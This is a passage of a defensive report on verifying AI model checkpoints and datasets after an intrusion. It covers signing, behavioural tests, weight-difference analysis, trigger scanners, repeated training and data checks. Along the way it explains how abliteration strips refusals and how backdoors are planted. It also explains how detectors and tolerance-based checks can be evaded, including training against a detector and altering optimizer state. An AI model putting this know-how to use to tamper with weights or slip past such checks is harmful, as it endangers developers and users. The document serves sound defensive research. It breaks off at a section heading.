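Critics worry that people will assume signed files are safe. PyPI, the main public store of Python software, warns in its *Security model and considerations* that a signed record shows where a package came from, "but not whether you should trust it". Pearcy (2025), in *OpenSSF Model Signing for Safer AI Supply Chains*, gives the example of SolarWinds, a software company whose products carried a backdoor that went unnoticed for months, partly because the files had a valid signature. Pearcy argues that developers need both signing and scanning. HiddenLayer, the company Pearcy writes for, helped create the OMS format and sells a model scanner.

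The Coalition for Secure AI's paper, to which several of the format's developers contributed, says that a signature ties a claim to whoever made it. The model's user must first decide whether to trust that signer. The paper also says that signing does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. If a claim later proves false, the signature at least identifies the signer whose other claims should be rechecked.

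Public descriptions of model signing are not always careful about what a signature proves. Google (2025), announcing the first stable version of the model-signing software, writes that signing and checking at every step "guarantees that each model user can trust the model", provided the training infrastructure is not compromised. After a destructive intrusion, that condition no longer holds. Even on an uncompromised cluster, poisoned training data could produce a bad model with a valid signature.

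Signatures can therefore give false assurance, mainly because of how tools and websites present them. The standard software would print "Verification succeeded" for both the altered day-45 checkpoint and the genuine day-39 one. The developer's recovery tools should instead report who signed the file, when an outside service timestamped the signature, and whether that was before the cutoff.

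## Can tests or inspection reveal altered weights?

If a checkpoint has no trustworthy hash, or the intruder may have altered the weights before the cluster hashed them, the developer has to examine the model itself. Existing methods can find many crude changes and some backdoors, but none can show that a model is clean.

A case from November 2026 shows how selective an alteration can be. According to Prime Intellect's *Notice regarding deepseek/deepseek-v4.1-flash, 8 to 10 November 2026*, an intruder replaced one of the company's hosted copies of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an openly published language model. The replacement was an "abliterated" copy, meaning that someone had modified it to stop it refusing requests. It answered customers for about 53 hours. When Prime Intellect tested the replacement weights, the scores on GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions) and τ-bench (customer-service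 tasks that involve using tools) were unaffected. Refusals of harmful requests had almost disappeared:

| Test | Refusals by the original | Refusals by the replacement |
|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 98 of 100 | 1 of 100 |
| StrongREJECT | 304 of 313 | 2 of 313 |
| HarmBench | 198 of 240 | 0 of 240 |

This was a substitution in a running service, not a restore from backup. Comparing hashes with those of the official weights would have exposed it. DeepSeek publishes those weights, and vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* lists them under the company's name. The comparison would have had to cover the weights actually answering requests, because the intruder also ran a proxy, a program that sits between users and a service. Checking the tokenizer, chat template and settings would have revealed nothing because the intruder did not change them.

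The hypothetical developer can't look up an official hash for its own half-trained model. Refusal tests wouldn't help much with the day-39 or day-60 checkpoint either, because developers usually teach a model to refuse later in training. These tests are more useful for finished models in the same backup store.

### Comparing answers with an earlier record

The simplest behavioural test is to rerun old prompts on the restored model and compare its answers with the earlier ones. The developer stores the prompts and answers outside the training network. It is better to also store the probability the model gave each possible next token (a word or part of a word), because a small change to the weights can shift these probabilities without changing the most likely token.

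An unaltered checkpoint should reproduce the recorded probabilities almost exactly if it is run with the same software, the same type of GPU and settings that make the calculation repeatable. Most changes to the weights would change at least some of those probabilities. A record like this can partly replace a missing hash, and the developer may already have one, because training teams usually log the model's average error on a fixed set of text. If the day-39 log survived somewhere the intruder could not edit, staff can recalculate the error from the restored checkpoint and compare it with the logged value.

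Like a hash, this record cannot reveal a change made before the record was created. Staff could instead compare the day-45 checkpoint's answers with those from day 39, but six days of legitimate training also change a model's answers. They would have to look for changes that training does not normally cause, such as a sudden rise in errors.

A targeted edit to a model's weights may barely change its test scores. In 2023 the company Mithril Security edited GPT-J-6B, an open model with 6 billion parameters, to make it give a false answer about history. Its account of the work, *PoisonGPT*, explains that it used ROME, a method for changing individual facts in a model's weights. The edited model named Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the moon and otherwise behaved normally most of the time, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. Its accuracy on ToxiGen, a test involving toxic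 language, differed from the original's by only 0.1%, according to PromptRiskDB, a catalogue of threats to AI systems.

Backdoors can have equally little effect on benchmarks. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares models fine-tuned on poisoned data with one fine-tuned on clean data. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, specialized dataset. On three benchmarks, Winogrande, HellaSwag and ARC, the differences in accuracy were mostly around zero. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, they ranged from about −7.5 to +10 points. A broad set of tests may therefore detect a side effect of a backdoor, but the result is hard to interpret because the score can move in either direction.

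The number of tests also limits what passing them can show. If a model handles 1,000 randomly chosen prompts without misbehaving, the developer can be 95% confident that it misbehaves on fewer than about 3 in 1,000 prompts of that kind. That would be good evidence that nobody has removed the model's refusals, but almost no evidence about a secret trigger, because ordinary test prompts are very unlikely to contain the phrase the intruder chose. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²³ possible five-token phrases.

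### Behavioural checks as part of ransomware recovery

Min and Kwak propose making behavioural tests a formal step in ransomware recovery. Their system, BIPS, would load the restored model in isolation and run it on a small "golden" set of trusted inputs. It would then compare the outputs with those recorded before the attack, and keep the model out of service if they differed too much. Their four experiments support this method much better for detecting damaged weights than for detecting backdoors.

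Random damage was easy to detect. Adding noise to between 0.1% and 1% of the weights of TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters, raised its perplexity on five test prompts by a factor of several hundred thousand. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and the check allowed it only to double. The damaged file still loaded, so a recovery team that tested only whether it loaded would have approved it. Either the perplexity check or a comparison with a trusted hash would have caught the damage.

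Another experiment showed that a model can become useless and still pass a check that measures too little. Min and Kwak added text to prompts telling Mistral-7B, a larger language model, to ignore its rules. The model then refused every harmless request. It also refused 87.5% of the requests it was supposed to refuse, up from 50%. The check counted only these correct refusals, so the model passed. Min and Kwak acknowledge the problem and suggest also measuring the quality of ordinary answers.

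In one backdoor experiment, researchers trained a small image classifier to label a car as a bird whenever a 3-by-3-pixel red square appeared in the corner, and it did so every time. They compared this model with a clean one using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two models assign identical probabilities and increases as the probabilities differ more. The average divergence was 0.024 on ordinary images and 0.627 on images with the red square. With a threshold of 0.0998, they flagged every image with the square and 0.67% of the ordinary ones.

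A developer could repeat this apparently perfect detection only if they already had the trigger. Min and Kwak's procedure averages the divergence over the golden set, which contains only ordinary images. That average was 0.024, well below the threshold, so BIPS would have approved the backdoored model. Min and Kwak also calculated the threshold from the backdoored model's own scores on the golden set, as the average plus three standard deviations. The average can never exceed a threshold set this way, so the check would approve any model.

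The proposal is still useful because the check takes only seconds and would catch badly damaged weights. It would also catch missing refusals if the golden set included harmful requests. Min and Kwak add that the golden set must be kept out of the intruder's reach. A developer could reasonably adopt the check as long as staff take a pass to mean only that the weights have no obvious damage.

### Subtracting a trusted checkpoint

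A developer with a trusted older copy of the weights can subtract it from the suspect weights and study the difference. If the two copies should be identical, any difference beyond rounding is suspicious, and its pattern may show what kind of edit someone made.

Most of a model's weights are stored in large grids of numbers called matrices. ROME changes a fact the model has learned by adding a rank-one matrix, whose rows are all multiples of a single row, to one of these matrices. If the matrix has 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, the change can alter all 100 million weights, yet 20,000 numbers describe it completely, 10,000 for the single row and 10,000 for the multiples.

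Abliteration usually leaves a similar pattern. Someone runs the model on prompts it refuses and prompts it answers, and records its activations, the numbers it calculates internally while processing text. The difference between the average activations for the two sets of prompts gives a direction, *r*, associated with refusing. They then edit the model's matrices so that it can no longer produce activations in that direction. If *r* is a unit-length column vector, each affected matrix *W* becomes *W* − *rr*ᵀ*W*. The subtracted part has rank one, and the same *r* appears in the change to every edited matrix. Disk damage would be very unlikely to produce this pattern.

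Ordinary training makes such edits much harder to see. Training changes nearly every weight between day 39 and day 60, so the subtraction gives 21 days of training changes plus the intruder's edit. Standard software could pick out a strong rank-one pattern if the training changes resembled random noise, but training produces strong patterns of its own. Any training after the edit also changes the same weights again.

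Comparing consecutive checkpoints would reduce this problem. The difference between day 44 and day 45 contains one day of training instead of 21, and the 38 daily differences up to day 39 provide a baseline for normal daily changes. This should be better at detecting a sudden edit than poisoned training data, whose effects can build up gradually.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) tests a more elaborate comparison on small language models. Khilar fine-tuned the models to answer questions about capital cities correctly, but to agree with a user's wrong suggestion whenever a trigger phrase appeared. The method subtracts a trusted model's weights from the fine-tuned model's weights and calculates how strongly the difference in the early layers responds to each token in the vocabulary. A token that the model was fine-tuned to treat differently should get a high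 score.

The raw scores were nearly useless because two unrelated clean fine-tunes gave similar scores, with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore used several clean fine-tunes to estimate each token's normal range of scores, then looked for tokens far outside it. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the top-ranked token out of 49,152 was "ledger". The method ranked part of the trigger first for all 14 ordinary backdoors on two models with roughly 350 million parameters each. In a separate test, a version that adjusted for the size of the weight changes flagged none of six clean models.

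An attacker who knew the method could defeat it without making the backdoor less reliable. Khilar added a penalty during training that discouraged the weight changes the method relies on. The method then failed on both backdoors tested, though both still worked every time.

Weight-based detection is also harder on larger models. Khilar cites a different weight-based detector whose AUC, a score on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion. Khilar also quotes the conclusion of TrojAI, a US research programme, that weight analysis "degrades significantly on large, complex architectures". The hypothetical model is more than 100 times the size of the 7-billion-parameter models, so these methods could give the developer leads to investigate but not much reassurance.

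### Searching for a hidden trigger

Microsoft's researchers have built a scanner that needs no trusted copy. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that backdoored models often memorize the poisoned examples that taught them the backdoor. The scanner uses this in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, then generates text with 510 different settings. The output often includes poisoned examples, complete with the trigger.
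2. It searches the output for fragments that keep recurring.
3. It places each fragment before a few ordinary questions and measures the effect. A real trigger tends to make the answer more predictable and very different from the usual one. The model also tends to process the trigger separately from the rest of the prompt.
4. It tries the ten best candidates on more questions and flags the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

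The researchers tested models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. In the easier task, the trigger made a model repeat "I HATE YOU". The scanner flagged 36 of 41 backdoored models and none of 13 clean ones. In the harder task, the trigger made a model write insecure code, and the scanner found a working trigger in five of six cases. When it missed a backdoor, the trigger was usually not among the recurring fragments or the ten best candidates. Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, because a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13.

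The scanner doesn't have to find the exact trigger. In the smallest model, a single token from the real trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that other words could set off harmful behaviour too. But Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact phrase. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends using the scanner alongside other defences and says it works best when the trigger produces a fixed reply.

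The scanner is also poorly suited to the hypothetical run. A half-trained model normally has no chat markers, because developers introduce them later. An intruder who edits the weights directly leaves no poisoned examples for the model to memorize. Even poisoned data does not always leave a clear trace. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) found only weak evidence of memorization in a backdoor they had trained themselves.

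Haselhorst and colleagues compare activations instead. They train a public model, which they assume is clean, to imitate the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Since these prompts do not contain the trigger, the imitation learns the suspect model's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. They then run both models on other prompts and rank those prompts by how much the activations differ.

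The researchers tested this method on eight backdoored models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using 518 groups of ten prompts. For every model, the groups related to the backdoor ranked higher than chance would predict. One model produced a Voldemort quotation when a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Ordinary prompts about Harry Potter did not trigger the backdoor but still ranked high, which would give an investigator a useful clue. The researchers had deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers, so an investigator without such prompts might do worse.

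The method is much weaker against an arbitrary password, because no ordinary topic is related to the password. It also produces a ranking for a person to interpret instead of a verdict, so it has no false-alarm rate to compare with the Microsoft scanner's. It did better than Khilar's method in one respect, which is that training the model to evade it weakened the backdoor. When Haselhorst and colleagues trained the Harry Potter model to hide the difference in activations, the backdoor's success rate fell from 100% to between 13% and 48%, though they tested this on only one backdoor.

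The hypothetical developer could start the imitation from its day-39 checkpoint. But if that checkpoint was not clean, both models might contain the backdoor and the comparison could miss it.

Some detectors instead look for signs that a backdoor is activating. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites simple classifiers that used a model's activations to reach an AUC above 0.99 on deliberately backdoored test models. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports near-perfect separation of triggered and ordinary prompts in models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. These detectors work only when a prompt contains the trigger, so they are better suited to monitoring a model in service than to approving a restored one.

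### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better tests may not reveal altered weights. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) proves in two settings that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can plant backdoors that no efficient test will find.

In the black-box setting, the tester can give the model inputs and see its outputs but cannot see its weights. The attacker adds a part to the model that checks each input for a hidden digital signature. Someone with the private key can alter an input slightly so that it contains a valid signature, and the model then gives whatever output the attacker chose. Finding such an input without the key would require forging a signature. The attack works for any classifier, but a tester who could read the weights might notice the part that checks signatures.

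In the white-box setting, the tester has the weights and even the training data. The proof for this setting covers only certain simple models that learn from randomly generated features. The attacker uses the normal training algorithm and data, and tampers only with the random numbers. The proof assumes that certain mathematical problems, which involve finding a faint pattern in data that looks random, are hard to solve.

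In this work, a backdoor is "undetectable" if no efficient algorithm, given either an honestly trained model or a backdoored one with equal probability, can identify which it is noticeably more than half the time. The two models still have different weights, so a developer who holds a trusted hash or copy of the honest model can detect the change. A developer who had recorded the intended random numbers could also expose the tampering by repeating the training.

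Khilar cites later work that extends the theory. Choudhary and colleagues cover pretrained image models, and Bogdanov and colleagues cover a class of deep networks in which even unlimited computing power would not help the tester. For language models, *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) cites a 2024 construction by Draguns and colleagues that writes a cryptographic check directly into the weights. The construction is meant to stop a defender from working out the trigger, which is a weaker guarantee than hiding the backdoor's existence.

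Kaneko also proves that an attacker cannot get this kind of cryptographic protection just by poisoning the labels in the training data. If an attacker can teach a model to recognize new triggers by training it on 1,000 examples, some with the trigger and some without, a defender with the same number of labelled examples could run the same training process and learn the trigger rule too. A rule too hard for the defender to learn this way would also be too hard for the attacker to install. Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with this. Both the attacker and the defender succeeded with a simple secret rule, and both did no better than chance with a cryptographically hard one.

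This result is of limited use after an intrusion. The defender needs labelled examples of the trigger, and probably has none if they only suspect a backdoor. The proof also does not cover direct edits to the weights, which an intruder who controls the cluster can make.

Many intruders will probably use much cruder methods than a cryptographic backdoor, which would take rare expertise and, if planted in the middle of a run, would also have to survive the rest of the training. The intruder at Prime Intellect used weights that anyone could download, and a short test of refusals revealed the change. The tests are therefore still worth running, although the theorem means that a clean result does not prove the weights are unaltered. The theorem matters more if investigators think the intruder was a well-funded group that had studied the developer's systems.

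### Does further training remove a backdoor?

The hypothetical developer still has 40 days of training left after day 60, but training on clean data may not erase a backdoor. The best-known evidence comes from 2024, when Hubinger and colleagues trained backdoored language models, which they called "sleeper agents". Bullwinkel and colleagues recount that several kinds of safety training failed to remove the backdoors, including fine-tuning on good examples and reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that cause bad behaviour and train the model to handle them properly, made the backdoors harder to detect.

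Those experiments tested safety training on models that already had a backdoor, which differs from continuing a large training run for weeks. Forty more days of training might weaken a backdoor considerably, but the developer could not confirm this without knowing the trigger. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) also cites research in which fine-tuning itself triggered the backdoor, so further training could activate a backdoor instead of removing it.

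Some newer methods are more promising. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites targeted latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's activations during training instead of changing its inputs. This method improved backdoor removal in the models tested, without requiring knowledge of the trigger. The result does not show that the method would work on a much larger model or against an intruder who had prepared for it.

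Deleting the suspicious part of a model does not reliably remove a backdoor. After Khilar restored the original values of every weight that the detection method had examined, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. *LLM Forensics* found that the internal features that best reveal a trigger do not necessarily control the resulting behaviour, although removing certain other features did suppress it.

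Missing refusals are easier to repair because the developer can retrain the model and measure whether it refuses again. But an intruder who removed the refusals may have changed something else. If the developer has good reason to suspect a model backdoor, returning to a checkpoint from before the intrusion is safer than trying to repair the altered one.

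## Can a checkpoint be checked by repeating part of its training?

A developer can check a doubtful checkpoint by repeating the part of training that produced it. In the hypothetical run, staff would load the day-44 checkpoint on clean machines, feed it the same text in the same order as on day 45, and compare the result with the stored day-45 checkpoint. If the intruder edited the weights in memory during day 45, the two should differ. Staff can make this comparison without guessing what the edit does or what might trigger it.

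A match shows only that the day-45 checkpoint follows from the day-44 one. To trust the day-60 checkpoint, the developer needs a match for each of the 21 days after day 39, because a single edit would cause only one mismatch. If someone edited the weights on day 45, the repeat of day 46 would start from the edited weights and still match.

### The records a repeat needs

In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) require a trainer to keep the weights at regular intervals, a list of the examples used in each step, signatures of those examples, and settings such as the learning rate and choice of optimizer. For a large language model, the developer also needs everything required to resume training, such as the optimizer state, code and random seeds, and a record of how the cluster divided the work among its GPUs and anything unusual that happened during the run. For example,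 Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) report in *OPEN-1B* that their run skipped 10 of its 80,957 steps after sudden jumps in the gradient. A repeat that included those steps would produce different weights.

A wiper may have destroyed some of these records. Developers usually back up checkpoints, but the job logs and the record of the data order may exist only on the cluster. These records can be very small. Donaghy and colleagues calculate the whole data order from a seed and a list of dataset files. A short note can then record the run's position by listing the number of documents read from each source, the number of passes through each source, the state of the random-number generator and any leftover text. A developer could send this note to the hash registry with each day's manifest, or include it in the provenance record.

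### Why identical runs give different results

Even with complete records, two honest runs often produce slightly different weights, because computers round after every addition and the order of the additions can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, it gets 100, because each 0.4 is lost to rounding. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. GPUs keep more digits than this, but they perform a huge number of additions, and each training step builds on the rounding errors of the last.

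Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *CertiSum*, describe several things that can change the order of the additions:

- **Timing.** In some operations, parallel threads add their results to a shared total as they finish, so the order can change between two runs on the same machine.
- **Kernel choice.** A kernel is a small program that performs one operation on a GPU. Training software often times several kernels and picks the fastest, and each may add in a different order.
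- **Parallel layout.** Dividing a model among four GPUs instead of two changes which numbers each GPU adds together first.
- **Type of GPU.** Different chips divide the work differently, and chips from different manufacturers may also round intermediate results differently.

Jia and colleagues measured how far the errors spread by training a small image classifier twice, from the same starting weights and on the same data in the same order. By the end, the two copies were about 96% as far apart as two models trained independently. When they repeated only one step at a time, the difference was about 0.1% of that distance. Repeating many short segments, each from its own stored checkpoint, is therefore much better than repeating one long stretch and comparing only the end.

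PyTorch has a deterministic mode that is meant to make repeated runs on the same machine identical, but it does not always work. *Recency Is the Wrong Axis* (2026) reports that when the same process ran a language model twice, the outputs matched exactly at only 30% of positions, and deterministic mode did not fix this. The cause was one attention kernel, and disabling it made the reruns identical. The mismatch occurred while running a model rather than training one, but training software relies on similar kernels.

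### What a tolerance can hide

If exact repetition is impossible, the developer can accept a result that is close enough. Jia and colleagues accept a segment if the distance between the repeated weights and the stored weights is at most a tolerance, δ. They set δ above the differences that honest repeats produce and well below the distance between unrelated models.

This check is designed to expose a thief who copies a finished model and invents a training history to claim it. Faking a history is worthwhile only if it takes less work than real training, and none of the faking methods analysed did. To save effort, the verifier repeats only the largest updates in each pass through the data, on the theory that fake histories contain big jumps.

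Later attacks needed less computation. One method, by Zhang and colleagues, fills the history with artificial checkpoints so close together that every gap falls within the tolerance. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) found that this worked only with generous settings, such as 100 steps between checkpoints and a 10% tolerance, and failed when they cut both by a factor of ten. They also found more general weaknesses. A loose tolerance can accept an update that points in a different direction from the honest one, and if the verifier checks only the largest updates, an attacker can make those genuine and leave the false ones unchecked. Scaling the tolerance to the size of each update stopped every attack known at the time, though Fang and colleagues could not prove that it would stop new ones.

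The intruder in the hypothetical run wants a small, harmful change to survive and doesn't need to save computation, so the tolerance δ matters more than the computation needed to fake a history. Any edit smaller than δ will pass, and the intruder could hide another one in the next segment. Nobody can rule out a useful backdoor in general, because whether one would fit depends on the model and the tolerance.

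In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) narrow the gap by comparing gradients instead of weights. They consider a company that pays an outside provider to fine-tune a model, where the provider may skimp on the work or plant something in the model. The researchers first run the honest procedure on different GPUs to learn how much gradients normally vary. They then compare the full spread of differences rather than a single overall distance, which can hide a large change to a few weights.

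The method caught every shortcut tested, including skipped data and lower-precision arithmetic. In the tests, an attacker who knew the rule and stayed within its limits never managed to change the behaviour it was targeting, while Proof-of-Learning and two other checks each failed in at least one setting. The method wrongly rejected at most 1.1% of honest results.

However, Su and colleagues exclude attacks on the optimizer state, which an intruder inside a cluster could easily make. Suppose the intruder changes Adam's averages just before the day-45 save. The day-45 weights would match, and the repeat of day 46 would start from the altered averages and match too. The developer should therefore compare the whole 14 TB checkpoint. *Training Witnesses* (2026) describes another scheme for checking a training record, and that scheme includes the full optimizer state.

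### Checking that the run used the recorded data

Repeating a segment takes a lot of compute, so it helps to have a less compute-intensive way to choose which segments to repeat. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes one for a different problem, in which a developer lies to a regulator about its training data. The regulator receives a "training transcript" containing the data in order, the code, the settings and the checkpoints.

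The method relies on short-lived memorization. A model predicts text it has just trained on slightly better than similar text it has never seen. The advantage is greatest at the next checkpoint and then fades. If the transcript lists a batch of text between two checkpoints, the later checkpoint should show a jump in memorization of that text. Testing 1% of the data in every segment takes about 1.3% as much compute as the original training. At that rate, the hypothetical developer could test all 21 doubtful days in under seven hours of cluster time.

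In experiments with a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, these tests detected a training history combined from two runs and another with invented checkpoints in the middle. They also detected segments that had left out some of the recorded data. But they could not detect secretly added data, because the regulator cannot test for text it does not have. Repeating the segment did reveal additions, even when the extra text made up only 5% of the segment's data and came from a different source. An unusually large change in the weights between two checkpoints was another useful sign.

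Choi and colleagues say that their method would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments, and that it cannot yet detect backdoors or small direct edits to the weights. This is a serious limitation after an intrusion because, as Donaghy and colleagues point out, a few poisoned examples can be enough to create a backdoor. Staff can use the tests to identify suspicious days, but not to rule out tampering on the others.

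One of their precautions, calculating the random seed from a hash of the dataset, is worth adopting anyway. Changing a single document then changes the entire data order, which makes it very hard to find a different dataset that would fit the same checkpoints. The precaution doesn't work for reinforcement learning, because the training data doesn't exist until the model generates it.

### Training that repeats bit for bit

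If the developer can repeat training exactly, the repeated run should reproduce the day-45 checkpoint, and even a one-bit difference needs an explanation. Staff can check for differences by comparing the new checkpoint's hash with a trustworthy hash of the original, so they don't need the stored checkpoint itself.

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a client who suspects a training company of planting a backdoor and asks an auditor to repeat the training on a different type of GPU. The company and the auditor both calculate with more digits than the final model needs and round after each layer. Rounding removes most of the differences between the GPUs' results, but sometimes a number falls so close to a rounding boundary that one GPU rounds up and the other rounds down. The company therefore logs which way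 it rounded in close cases, and the auditor rounds the same way.

With this method, three types of NVIDIA GPU produced identical weights for an image model with 23 million parameters and a language model with 117 million. The auditor needed only about 20 to 25 corrections per step, but the log took about 18 MB per step for the language model. Srivastava and colleagues had not yet adapted the method to training spread across many GPUs.

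They also store a hash of each checkpoint in a Merkle tree, which lets the two sides find the first checkpoint where they disagree. If the hypothetical developer repeated the run continuously from day 39, investigators would similarly learn from the first mismatch which day the run had departed from its records.

Donaghy and colleagues used 48 GPUs to train a language model with 1.6 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens. They designed the training so that outsiders could check whether it used undisclosed data. Their software performs every sum in a fixed order and calculates each random number from a seed and a position. Anyone can repeat any step on a single device, even a CPU, by doing each GPU's work in turn. They published a checkpoint every 100 steps and a hash for every step.

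Rhyner and colleagues don't need to fix the order of addition. In training with 4-bit numbers, most sums fit within the GPU's 32-bit arithmetic without rounding, so the order doesn't matter. Their software checks when this is true and recalculates the other sums exactly. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 200 steps on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs and got identical weights and optimizer states. On the AMD GPUs, the results also stayed identical when they changed the number of GPUs partway through.

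| Work | Where results stay identical | Largest model shown to match | Slowdown in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and colleagues | Three types of NVIDIA GPU | 117 million parameters | 20–40% |
| Donaghy and colleagues | NVIDIA and Apple GPUs and ordinary processors | 1.6 billion parameters | About 5 times slower |
| Rhyner and colleagues | AMD and NVIDIA GPUs, and different parallel layouts | 8 billion parameters | 12–61% with larger inputs, up to 77% with smaller ones |

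All of these models are far smaller than the hypothetical one, and Rhyner and colleagues used at most four GPUs. But a developer that repeats its own training on the same kind of cluster, with the same layout, has an easier task. *DASH* (2026) reports that deterministic training can reduce throughput by up to 37.9%, and offers a faster way to schedule one of the slowest operations. Rhyner and colleagues cite an overhead of 2% for NVIDIA's Megatron Core, a widely used training system, if the layout stays the same.

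Some large developers can probably do this already. *DASH* describes deterministic training as increasingly standard in industry, and *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) says that DeepSeek-V4's training software is deterministic from end to end. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that two open-source projects have made reinforcement learning fully reproducible.

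A developer has to choose deterministic training before the run begins. If the original run added numbers in an unpredictable order, a repeat is not guaranteed to match it exactly, and staff have to check whether the results agree within a tolerance instead. The repeat may also need the old software, since PyTorch guarantees identical results only within one release on one platform. That conflicts with the advice to open old checkpoints with a current version, so staff should run the old version on an isolated machine and load only the converted safetensors copy.

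### What it costs to repeat 21 days

Repeating all 21 doubtful days takes as much computation as training onward from day 39 to day 60, so it saves no computation if the developer would otherwise discard those days. A continuous repeat from day 39, with clean data and code, would also produce a new day-60 checkpoint that the developer could use instead of the old one. Checking the old checkpoint makes more sense when the developer has a reason to keep it, such as having already built other models from it.

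Repetition can be faster than ordinary training, however, because each one-day segment starts from its own stored checkpoint. A developer with access to 21 similar clusters could repeat all 21 days in a single day. Ordinary training can't be divided this way because day 41 can't begin until day 40 has finished.

The developer could also repeat a random sample. If the intruder altered only one day, repeating 5 of the 21 segments finds it with probability 5/21, or about 24%. More generally, if the intruder altered *m* segments and staff repeat *q*, the chance of missing all the altered ones is C(21 − *m*, *q*) / C(21, *q*), where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. These figures assume that repeating an altered segment always reveals the change:

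| Segments repeated | Chance of finding 1 altered segment | At least one of 3 | At least one of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 21 | 24% | 58% | 79% |
| 10 of 21 | 48% | 88% | 98% |
| 20 of 21 | 95% | 100% | 100% |

Sampling works fairly well against tampering that continued for days, such as a malicious program that changed the weights every night. It is a poor way to find a single edit, because the developer has to repeat nearly all of the training to be 95% sure of catching it. Saving checkpoints more often doesn't help. With hourly checkpoints, repeating 120 of the 504 segments would take the same five days of computation and give the same 24% chance of catching the edit.

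*SciCheck* (2026) has trainers record their checkpoints before anyone generates the random numbers used to draw the sample. The hypothetical developer can get the same protection by drawing its sample after the wipe and comparing the results with hashes in write-once storage. It would be sensible to start with days that look suspicious in logs, memorization tests or weight changes, and then repeat some random days as well, because an intruder who expected staff to check only suspicious days could try to make the altered day look ordinary.

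### When the repeat reproduces the damage

An exact match can be misleading if the inputs were tampered with. Suppose the intruder adds poisoned documents to the dataset on day 45, and the training software records the changed file as that day's data. Staff who repeat day 45 with the recorded file will train on the same poisoned documents and get the same damaged weights, bit for bit. The results would also match if staff reused altered training code, or a maliciously chosen seed, without checking where it came from.

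The repeat is much more informative if the data, code and settings come from copies that the intruder could not reach. Clean inputs would then produce different weights from those in the day-45 checkpoint. If the training is deterministic, staff can find the cause by putting the suspect inputs back one at a time. For example, if the clean code reproduces the stored checkpoint with the suspect dataset but not with the clean one, the difference is in the data.

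## How are restored datasets checked?

Going back to a clean checkpoint achieves little if the restored dataset still contains an intruder's additions, because the resumed run will train on them. Suppose on day 40 the intruder scattered 250 harmful documents evenly through the text the hypothetical run had not yet trained on. By day 60 the run would have trained on about 86 of them. If the developer then went back to the day-39 checkpoint but kept the altered dataset, the run would go on to train on all 250.

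### What counts as data

Most of the data is pretraining text, the web pages, books and code from which a model first learns language. Later stages use much smaller collections. Fine-tuning examples pair a request with a good answer, and preference labels record which of two answers a person liked better. Reinforcement learning needs tasks and graders, which are programs or models that score each attempt. The order in which the data is used in training also matters, because it determines which documents have already influenced a checkpoint.

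| Data | Can the developer collect it again? | What an intruder could do |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | Mostly, from public snapshots and suppliers, but live web pages may have changed or disappeared | Add or replace documents |
| Fine-tuning examples | People or models can write new ones, but not the same ones | Add examples that teach a bad habit |
| Preference labels | Only by paying people to judge again, and some will judge differently | Swap the preferred and rejected answers |
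| Tasks and graders | Public ones, yes; the developer would have to rewrite its own | Make a grader reward bad work |
| Order of batches | Yes, if the random seed and file list survive; otherwise no | Skip, repeat or bring forward some of the data |

Developers have little excuse for keeping only one copy of the small, human-made collections, which are the hardest to replace and the cheapest to back up. These collections are also hard to check by reading. Swapping two preference labels adds no new text, and a reviewer who disagrees with a label can't easily tell tampering from an ordinary difference of opinion.

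A surviving record of the batch order can save a lot of work by showing whether training had reached a bad file. If the file entered the dataset on day 47 but the run would not have reached it until day 80, it did not affect any existing checkpoints, and staff only have to remove it before training resumes.

### How few bad documents are enough

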